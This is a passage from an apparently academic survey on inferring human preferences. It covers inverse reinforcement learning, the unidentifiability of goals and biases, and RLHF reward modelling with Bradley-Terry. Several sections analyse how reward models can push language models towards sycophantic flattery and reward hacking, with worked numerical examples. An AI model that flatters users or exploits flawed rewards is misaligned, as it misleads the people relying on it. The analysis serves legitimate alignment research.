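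The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

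The card house shows why a second environment helps. Suppose the owner can also take a longer route to the shelf, on which half of her card houses collapse. Using this route is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20 points to her. The system knows the longer route's risk but still believes that 20% of card houses collapse on the short one. The only values that now fit her choices on both routes are 20 for an intact arrival and −60 for a collapse. Both values are wrong, but the system can no longer conclude that she enjoys collapses.

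A third route could expose the mistake. If 30% of card houses collapse there, carrying one is worth −8 points to her, but the inferred values predict −4. She would choose that route less often than predicted, and no other pair of values would fit her choices on all three routes.

Villin and colleagues also consider experts who don't behave as the model assumes, for instance because the system has the wrong β. Their guarantees then hold with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. This error is much milder than in Skalse and Abate's worst cases, partly because the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. The designer must supply the features and the limit, and the method relies on a correct description of how each environment responds to the expert's actions.

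## Separating a person's goals from their biases

If a slightly wrong behaviour model can distort the inferred reward, a designer might prefer not to write one. She could instead train a neural network on many records of a person's behaviour to learn both what the person wants and how they fall short of getting it. Data would then replace the assumption that sceptics object to most. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without further assumptions, however much data the designer has.

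### One behaviour, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her skills, biases and blind spots. To make the system's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what she would do in every situation and only has to work out which planner and reward produced this behaviour.

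Suppose the owner can keep her card house or clear it away, and she always keeps it. At least four pairs explain this.

| Her planner | Reward for keeping | Reward for clearing | What a robot serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | 1 | −1 | Leave the cards |
| Picks the worst action | −1 | 1 | Clear them away |
| Keeps the cards whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |
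| Keeps the cards whatever the reward | −1 | 1 | Clear them away |

For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

Watching her in other situations doesn't help. If she also sorts her post and waters her plants, all her behaviour still fits a planner that picks the worst action, with every reward reversed. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that when the person behaves optimally, a small number of environments can be enough to determine her reward, apart from superficial differences such as its scale. Choosing environments this way works only if the observer already has a roughly correct model of her planner.

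A Bayesian would put a prior on planners. The likelihood of her behaviour under a given reward is then an average over planners, weighted by that prior. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this likelihood is undefined without the prior. Suppose the robot again starts with a probability of 0.3 that she wants the cards kept, and considers only the first two planners. If it gives them weights of 90% and 10%, seeing her keep the cards raises the probability to 0.79. If it gives them equal weights, the probability stays at 0.3. Her behaviour can correct the weights only if the designer already knows something about what she wants.

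The ambiguity can lead to large losses. Suppose the robot can't tell which of the first two rows is right, and leaves the cards with probability q. Its average loss is 2(1 − q) if the first row is right and 2q if the second is. Whatever q is, one of these is at least 1, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. One reviewer of an earlier draft for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, thought this part added little to that work and saw the argument about simplicity as the main contribution (NIPS reviews, 2018).

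### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

The theory that someone always picks the worst action sounds far-fetched, and scientists normally reject far-fetched theories by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

1. Applying a planner to a reward generates the person's behaviour. So no pair that fits her can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
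2. Anyone who has a program for her behaviour can turn it into a pair with a few more lines. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and runs the program. Another gives her a reward of 1 for doing whatever the program does, and a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
3. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
4. The pair that people would consider correct has to contain more, because it also specifies how badly she errs in each situation.

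The paper's example of the fourth step is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The correct pair has to include this bias and specify how strong it is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The simple pairs in step 2 contain none of this detail, because in both of them the person never makes a mistake.

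Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little to a program's length. So even if the correct pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would be nearly as simple.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. One objection is that she really does have goals and biases, so the shortest program for her behaviour might contain them. The pairs in step 2 would then be slightly longer than the correct pair, because each includes a copy of it. The same worry could apply to physics, where odd combinations of laws and initial conditions also fit every observation, yet few people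 doubt that simplicity helps there.

The objection shows that the conjecture is unproven, but I don't think a designer can rely much on the objection. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a theory's probability, so a theory that is "nearly as simple" can still be far less probable. If reversing both signs took ten bits, the reversed pair would be about 1,000 times less probable than the original. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed pair might be the shorter one. If a designer trusted simplicity, her conclusion about what the owner wants would therefore depend on which language she chose. The reviewer raised a related concern, that the draft put no upper limit on the constants in its proofs. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody has settled what makes a language "reasonable".

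The comparison with physics also fails in one respect. Physicists want to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has run, and a complete record of behaviour in every possible situation would let them do that. *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes this aim from finding out what people want in order to satisfy it. Two pairs of goals and biases can predict exactly the same behaviour while implying opposite things about what a person wants.

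### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

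Looking inside a person's head would not remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a very strong hand against a confident opponent. She may want to win, and expect to because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If she were a program, an engineer could read whether it estimates her chance of winning from her cards or from his confidence. The engineer would still have to assume that a variable named "cards" represents the cards, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

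This leaves open how much a designer has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann see many options between assuming a complete behaviour model and assuming only simplicity. Assuming that people choose good actions more often than bad ones rules out the planner that always picks the worst action, but it doesn't settle whether Alice procrastinates because she discounts the future or because she enjoys working under pressure.

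### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that treats mistakes as random noise can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish even later.

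They assume throughout that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they add one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

Algorithm 1 assumes that the designer knows the person's reward in some tasks. A neural network learns to predict her behaviour in those tasks from the known rewards, and so becomes a model of her planner. The algorithm then keeps the network fixed and adjusts its estimates of the rewards in the other tasks until the network's predictions match her behaviour.

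Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains a network, the planner, to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly, and uses it to make a first estimate of the person's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour, so the assumption affects only the starting point.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent planned optimally, and five had biases.

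- Two discounted the future hyperbolically. One of them didn't foresee that a small nearby reward would tempt it, and the other took a detour to avoid temptation.
- One looked only a few steps ahead.
- Two misjudged the risk of slipping, one as too low and the other as too high.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 received the true rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward an agent collects when it plans with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

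| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choices | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (close to optimal) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choices | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

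Among the methods that use a network, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. The gain was clearest for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where Algorithm 1 scored over 98% and the Boltzmann assumption scored about 76%.

The network only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner (last row), the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%, against 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 88.5% for Algorithm 2. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases, but their full results support this only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did far worse than either algorithm because it assumed that every choice was the best available. The results don't include an exact planner that allows for noise, which would have been the fairest comparison.

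The biases also did little harm in these tasks. The exact planner wrongly treated the five biased demonstrators as optimal, but still averaged 95.3% on them when they had no noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that this assumption can work here because an observer can tell which square is best as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it, and knowing that square is enough to collect nearly all the reward.

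### Better predictions and worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after they moved the walls. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator, including versions of Algorithm 2 without its starting point.

| How the planner and rewards were fitted | Starting point | Actions predicted | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In alternation | Optimal planner | 62.8% | 86.2% |
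| In alternation | None | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Together | Optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Together | None | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Rewards only, with an exact planner | Not needed | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The first two methods predict equally well, but the first recovers most of the reward and the second recovers none of it. A designer who compared them on held-out behaviour would have no reason to prefer the first. If she compared all five, she would choose the fourth, whose inferred reward is nearly worthless, and reject the last, whose reward is almost perfect. Accuracy is a rough measure here because several actions are often equally good on these grids, but a finer measure of prediction wouldn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

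This is the strongest experimental support in these studies for Christiano's objection, because the inferred reward was useful only under the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal.

### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The network learns to predict the reward from the behaviour, without learning a planner. The method treats behaviour as a sign of what a person wants, even if it isn't an attempt to get it, so the person can simply point at things.

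Suppose the training data include 100 owners who walked round their tables, and 66 of them wanted their card houses kept. If flattening a card house has a reward of −50 for those 66 and 0 for the rest, the network learns to predict −33 for flattening one after its owner makes a detour. The cleaning robot calculated the same average loss from its hand-written prior and likelihood, but here the mix of owners in the training data replaces both. If the designer had recruited mostly people who love card houses, the network would have predicted a larger penalty after the same detour.

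The paper proves that, with unlimited data, this method does as well as any method could using the same behaviour. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough and finds the best fit, that the labelled states cover everywhere the robot might go, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. The training data covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. A score of 1 means the new policy ended at the goal, and a score of 0 means it ended no closer than it started. In one test, the arm in the pick-and-place demonstrations only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. The method still scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward. Methods that imitate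 demonstrations scored zero or less.

The researchers also tried demonstrations that consistently reached towards the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The method still inferred nearly optimal behaviour. Such a demonstrator resembles the planner that picks the worst action, and known rewards allow the system to recognise it.

With less data, performance fell, especially on the harder task. In this test, the demonstrators circled around a wrong position.

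| Tasks with known rewards | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Training on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

When the labelled states did not cover regions that the robot later explored, the network sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit. Reward models trained on images of successful outcomes fail in much the same way.

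The researchers also ran a version of the method on Shah and colleagues' grids. It came close to the maximum and did at least as well as Algorithm 1 for all 12 kinds of demonstrator. This suggests that much of the loss in 2019 came from learning a planner and then working backwards through it, not from a lack of information in the demonstrations. But this performance doesn't weaken the impossibility result, because the system received thousands of true rewards.

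### People who are still learning

Both methods with known rewards assume that a person's way of planning stays the same. Someone who is still discovering which films she likes doesn't fit that assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies what an observer can infer from her choices while she learns. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and what the observer can infer depends on how she learns.

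Suppose first that she is a no-regret learner, meaning her average shortfall from always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find her favourite by assuming it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total shortfall over 1,000 evenings is 30 points, the observer's is at most 31.

But the observer can't learn how much she likes anything else. If she watches a thriller every evening, she may enjoy only thrillers, or she may enjoy every genre equally. Any guess the observer makes will be wrong by at least half the difference between these two rewards in one of the cases, and observing her for more evenings doesn't reduce the error. If thrillers become unavailable, the observer doesn't know what to suggest instead.

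Now suppose she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and her estimates of her own enjoyment become accurate over time. If β is 1 and she has watched 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 documentaries, the observer can estimate that she enjoys thrillers 1.25 points more than comedies (log(70/20)) and comedies 0.69 points more than documentaries (log(20/10)). The paper proves that if her errors shrink quickly enough, the error in the observer's estimates shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices, so 100 times as many choices make it about ten times smaller.

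So an observer learns more from someone who makes worse mistakes less often than from someone who stops making mistakes. But the observer needs the right β to do this, and can't find it by counting the person's choices. Both guarantees rely on a normative assumption, either that the person eventually chooses well or that her remaining errors follow a known formula, and neither assumption holds for someone who never notices her bias.

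### What known rewards cost

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knows a person's planner and her behaviour can deduce her reward. This fails for a planner that ignores the reward, but it is reasonable to hope that it holds for most people, and Algorithm 1 depends on it. However, somebody has to supply rewards to learn the planner.

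In the experiments with known rewards, the simulator supplied them. With real people, a designer could use games with a score, or facts that hardly anyone disputes. *Supervised Reward Inference* mentions earlier work that estimated people's driving skill using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad. Specifying rewards this way is easier than writing a reward for the final task, because the designer can choose practice tasks whose rewards are easy to write.

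If she gets one of those rewards wrong, the system will learn a bias the person doesn't have. Suppose she records that owners want their tables clear, when many want to keep their card houses. A network that learns from this will treat keeping a card house as a typical human error, and may then correct for the same supposed error in other tasks.

The biases also have to carry over from one task to another. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way across tasks, but they call this assumption very strong because people probably have different habits of thought for different kinds of task. Suppose the designer learns from board games that the owner overlooks something important 10% of the time, but at home, where she is busier, she does so 50% of the time. One morning she brushes past the table with the card house. As before, she does this with probability 0.1 if she has seen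 the cards and wants them kept, and with probability 0.8 if she hasn't seen them or wants the table clear.

| Chance that she overlooks the cards | Chance of brushing past if she wants them kept | Probability that she wants them kept, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (from board games) | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 50% (at home) | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45 | 0.19 |

The robot clears the table if the probability is below 1 in 11 (0.09). It flattens the card house if it uses the 10% figure from board games, and leaves the cards alone if it uses the correct figure of 50%. More data from board games would only make the 10% estimate more precise. To find the correct figure, the designer would have to study the owner at home, in cases where she already knows what the owner wants.

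## Language models tuned on human comparisons

Developers of language models learn what people want by showing them two answers and asking which is better, and rarely infer it from everyday behaviour. Choosing between two answers seems much easier to model than procrastination, and developers nearly always model the choice with the same short formula.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on huge collections of writing, which gives it a probability for every possible answer to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then changes those probabilities.

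1. People, called annotators, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r. They use the Bradley-Terry likelihood, under which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).
3. They tune the language model to earn a high average score, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original.

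The Bradley-Terry model is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with the rationality coefficient fixed at 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. In this section, β is the weight of the penalty, so a high β keeps the tuned model close to the original.

### The tuned model as a posterior

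The best possible result of the third step has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read as a posterior:

tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β).

The original model is the prior, and exp(reward/β) takes the place of the likelihood. This is Levine's planning as inference with β as the temperature, except that the prior over actions is learned from text instead of chosen by a designer.

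Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and his coauthors call this distribution collapse, and cite studies of translation, summaries, stories and code in which text became less fluent and less varied. With the penalty, the formula implies that answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. If the original model writes three rhymed birthday messages for every unrhymed one, and both kinds earn the same reward, the tuned model should also write three to one.

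However, collapse isn't always bad. Someone who asks for a diagnosis wants the most probable one, and a designer who needs ten different birthday messages could reward variety directly. Korbak and colleagues accept that people often want only the best translation or summary, but point out that a full distribution also shows the model's uncertainty. Another reason for the penalty, which doesn't depend on the Bayesian reading, is that the reward model is more likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on.

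They see a more fundamental advantage in separating modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing the distribution of answers the developer wants, and inference means producing answers from it. To ban curse words, for example, she can multiply the original probability of each answer by 0 if it contains one and by 1 if it doesn't. She can then approximate this target by tuning the model, or leave the model unchanged and discard answers that contain curse words. If the results are bad, she can ask whether she chose the wrong target or approximated the right one poorly.

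Experiments on tasks with checkable answers show why this distinction helps. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with the usual penalty still led to a single style of solution. The formula doesn't predict this if the original model used several equally successful styles, so the approximation may be the cause. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a strong penalty did preserve variety on one task, with a diversity score of 0.93 compared with 0.91 for the original model. On another task, a model trained with a penalty of the same strength solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed solutions found earlier in training. The likely explanation, from *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), is that staying close to the original model helps when that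 model is already capable and holds back learning when it is weak.

The economist Gans (2026) makes a related argument in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that developers should often train a system to predict accurately and apply preferences afterwards. The cleaning robot does this when it calculates a probability and then applies the losses of 50 and 5. If the owner's losses change, the robot needs only a new threshold. A robot trained directly on the losses could be unable to distinguish cases that the new threshold treats differently. Gans makes an exception for users who can't easily turn probabilities into decisions, and people who want a chatbot to answer a question are often in that position.

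None of this makes the reward easier to specify. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, and acknowledge that its scores depend on who the annotators are, their instructions and their pay. They also say that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, a free parameter like the learning rate in loss-based posteriors.

### How far the learned prior protects

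Nobody has to write the original model's probabilities by hand, and anyone with access to the model can measure them. Suppose a user shows a chatbot her weak business plan. The original model gives a flattering answer with probability 0.1 and an accurate one with probability 0.9. The reward model scores the flattering answer 3 points higher, although the developer thinks it should score no higher.

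Tuning multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(3/β). At β = 1 this factor is 20, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 2.2 to 1. At β = 0.5 it is 403. The table shows how often the tuned model flatters her, including two cases in which the original model hardly ever flattered her.

| Flattery in the original model | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 80% |
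| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 29% |

The prior delays the damage but doesn't prevent it. To keep flattery below 5%, the original model would have to flatter in fewer than one in 380 answers at β = 1, and fewer than one in about 7,700 at β = 0.5. The prior may not favour good answers either, because it reflects how often people write something rather than whether they should. A prior learned from films of human cleaners has much the same problem.

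Under Bradley-Terry, a lead of 3 points means that annotators choose flattery in 95% of comparisons. A much weaker bias can also do harm. If annotators choose flattery 60% of the time, its lead is only 0.41 points, and the tuned model flatters 14% of the time at β = 1 but 87% of the time at β = 0.1. Tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies the model's original odds of flattery by the annotators' odds ten times, as if each judgement were ten independent pieces of evidence.

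Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for the change when there are many possible answers:

change in flattery = p(1 − p) × (average weight of flattering answers − average weight of accurate answers) / average weight of all answers.

Here p is the original probability of flattery, the weight of an answer is exp(reward/β), and the averages are taken under the original model. They write that a confident original model "effectively eliminates" the effect, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. But the bottom row of the table shows that a large enough difference in weights can overcome a small p.

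The formula also shows that flattery can become less common under a strong penalty and more common under a weak one. Suppose every accurate answer earns 1 point and 99% of flattering answers earn 0, but the other 1% earn 6 because of a phrase they contain. If 10% of answers are flattering before tuning, that share falls to 8% at β = 4 but rises to 17% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only the strong penalty would conclude that the reward discourages flattery.

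Picking the highest-scoring of several answers carries a similar risk. Suppose flattering answers always score higher than others, by any margin, and a chatbot picks the top-scoring of eight draws from the original model. It then flatters the user 57% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the eight draws is flattering.

Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they studied. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to keep such agreement from rising above its original level. For the business plan, the penalty would be 3 points and flattery would return to 10%. But someone must first notice the problem and identify which answers agree with false beliefs.

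### What Bradley-Terry predicts about people

Unlike the optimality variable, an annotator's choice is a real observation, so developers can test the likelihood. If annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the formula predicts that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. It also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people's preferences form cycles because different qualities can matter in different comparisons, but they don't say how often this happens with answers from language models. A group can produce a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

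*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to carry out such a test, although its subjects are language models choosing between films. It counts the sets of three films that form cycles and compares this count with the counts in data simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model and from coin tosses. It also checks how well the fitted scores predict choices on held-out pairs. Comparing the cycle counts is close to a posterior predictive check on a well-chosen discrepancy, like the number of Alice's last-day finishes.

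Developers could do the same with human annotators if their data included all three comparisons among three answers to the same prompt. With only two answers per prompt, no cycle can appear, and separate scores for the two answers could reproduce any split of votes. The data would then test only whether the neural network generalises across prompts.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, drops the reward model but still assumes the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO solves the posterior formula for the reward. An answer's reward is then β times the logarithm of the ratio of its tuned probability to its original probability, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. This lets developers fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

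Other methods replace the likelihood. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a general preference model that gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one score, so it can represent cycles. For example, three answers could be placed at equal distances around a circle, with each one beating the next. A developer using such a model has no single number to maximise, and has to decide what counts as the best answer when every answer loses to another.

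### What the scores mean when the formula is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones in average KL divergence. Pairs that annotators compare more often get more weight in this average.

Suppose answer A beats answer B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, an error of 10 percentage points that more data won't remove. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts 59% for A against B, which is nearly right. But it predicts 46% for both B against C and C against A, which reverses those two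 preferences. The ranking therefore depends partly on how often someone chose to have each pair compared.

Pukdee and coauthors confirmed the pattern in simulations. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted preferences was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 when they didn't. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so a developer who checked only whether the scores had stopped changing would miss the difference.

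Pukdee and colleagues also say that the formula is appropriate if, for each prompt, the process that produces the preferred answer is independent of the one that produces the rejected answer. Data made by editing a bad answer into a good one break this condition, so the model may be wrong for such data. They say the condition may be difficult to test on real preference data because answers vary in so many ways.

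Reward models trained on four real datasets agreed with a common set of test labels 74% to 82% of the time. Their accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered the differences that mattered in the test. But the test labels came from another reward model, so the experiment, like the earlier test on the Pong program, provides little evidence about whether people follow the formula.

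The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from random variation in each person's choices. Korbak and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one influential project and 72% in another. We would expect 68% agreement if every annotator independently chose A over B with probability 80% each time, or if 80% of annotators always preferred A and 20% always preferred B. Bradley-Terry gives A the same lead of 1.4 points in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because annotators would agree with their own earlier choices 68% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

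When groups disagree, the scores can also favour an answer that most people don't prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But B beats C every time, so B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins 60%. If all pairs appear equally often, Bradley-Terry gives B the highest score. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) cites work by Gölz and colleagues that finds a similar effect in DPO and compares it to a Borda count. In that election method, candidates get points for every rival they beat.

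Mohri and Zhong prove that a reward model can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still rank a pair of answers wrongly. In their example, the two answers are so similar that every network under consideration gives them almost equal scores, so networks that rank the pair wrongly have almost the same loss as networks that rank it correctly. Such mistakes may matter little when the answers are near-synonyms.

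### Whether annotators have a preference to measure

All these models rest on the assumption that an annotator's choice expresses a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many choices don't. It draws on sixty years of survey research, which has found that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that small changes in wording can change their answers.

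Some people in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets rated very similar material more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did, although some of the paired prompts differed in meaning. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 100 to one request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a similar request in different words.

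The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the material was exactly the same. They judged that 57% reflected no preference, 32% reflected a preference made up on the spot, 9% were mistakes such as careless reading, and one case reflected a real but unsettled view. These percentages apply only to cases selected for inconsistency, not to annotations in general. In PRISM, four out of five repeated ratings were within 15 points of each other. People may also be more consistent when they choose between two answers than when they pick a number.

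Still, inconsistency affected the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise biases ratings towards permissiveness. A simpler explanation might be that careless ratings fall nearer the middle of the scale, which would lower the averages if most prompts were harmful. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model trained on the ratings.

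Bradley-Terry can tolerate some of this noise. If 70% of annotators choose A nine times out of ten and the rest choose at random, A wins 78% of comparisons. The random annotators shrink A's lead from 2.2 to 1.3 points, but A still correctly ranks first. Bradley-Terry can't correct for choices that consistently follow something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the answers, so the reward model will learn to reward these features. Some researchers would add parameters for each annotator or question, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no such parameter turns an empty answer into evidence about values.

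What counts as an error also depends on why developers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for them.

| Role of the annotators | Suitable check | If most annotators prefer the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' own judgement to more cases | Compare with answers the designers have labelled | The designers can overrule them |
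| Provide evidence about a fact, such as whether the plan would work | Check their expertise, and whether they agree | They are probably wrong, and the designers need better-informed annotators |
| Decide on behalf of the public | Check that they are a representative sample | The designers have a reason to let the chatbot flatter |

The last column applies Coyne's distinction to the business plan. The reward model is wrong in the first two rows and may be right in the third, even though the comparisons and fitted scores are the same. If the annotators' task is to judge facts, a representative sample is no better as a check, and high agreement is not a sign of success when their task is to represent a divided public. Developers have to decide what counts as an error before they can test whether the likelihood models errors correctly.

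Christiano's objection applies here too, because Bradley-Terry is an error model. It treats every choice of the lower-scoring answer as noise that becomes rarer as the score gap grows. If annotators reliably but mistakenly favor flattering answers, the reward model learns flattery as something they want. It can then predict held-out comparisons perfectly and still overrate flattery by 3 points.

### Bayesian reward models and checks in 2026

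Most published work still uses a single score for each answer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) describes this as the standard pipeline and notes that such a score doesn't indicate how uncertain it is. Researchers have proposed alternatives, including the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), but a proposal isn't evidence that developers use the method in released products.

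Routine checks of the likelihood also seem uncommon. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely ask the same person to rate the same answer again. As a first step, they suggest repeating a small share of the questions, which would be fairly cheap. Developers' private checks may be different.

Hahami and colleagues consider two ways to represent uncertainty about rewards. A developer can train several reward models and see where they disagree, or replace the final layer of one network with a Bayesian version that gives a mean and a variance. The developer then has to turn the range of possible rewards into one number for tuning.

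Suppose ten reward models score the business plan answers. All ten score the accurate answer 0, eight score the flattering answer 3, and two score it −3. The original model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time, and β is 1.

| How the developer combines the ten scores | Reward for flattery | Flattery after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the average | 1.8 | 40% |
| Applies Bayes' rule with an optimality variable | 2.8 | 64% |
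| Uses the pessimistic rule | −1.4 | 3% |
| Takes the lowest score | −3 | 0.6% |

Bayes' rule gives the worst result in the table. It averages exp(reward) instead of the reward, so uncertainty raises the score of flattery, just as it raised the score the cleaning robot gave to carrying the card house to the shelf. The pessimistic rule averages exp(−reward/β), takes the logarithm and multiplies by −β, so low scores count for more. Hahami and colleagues derive it by imagining an opponent who can make the rewards worse but is penalized for departing from the ten models' scores.

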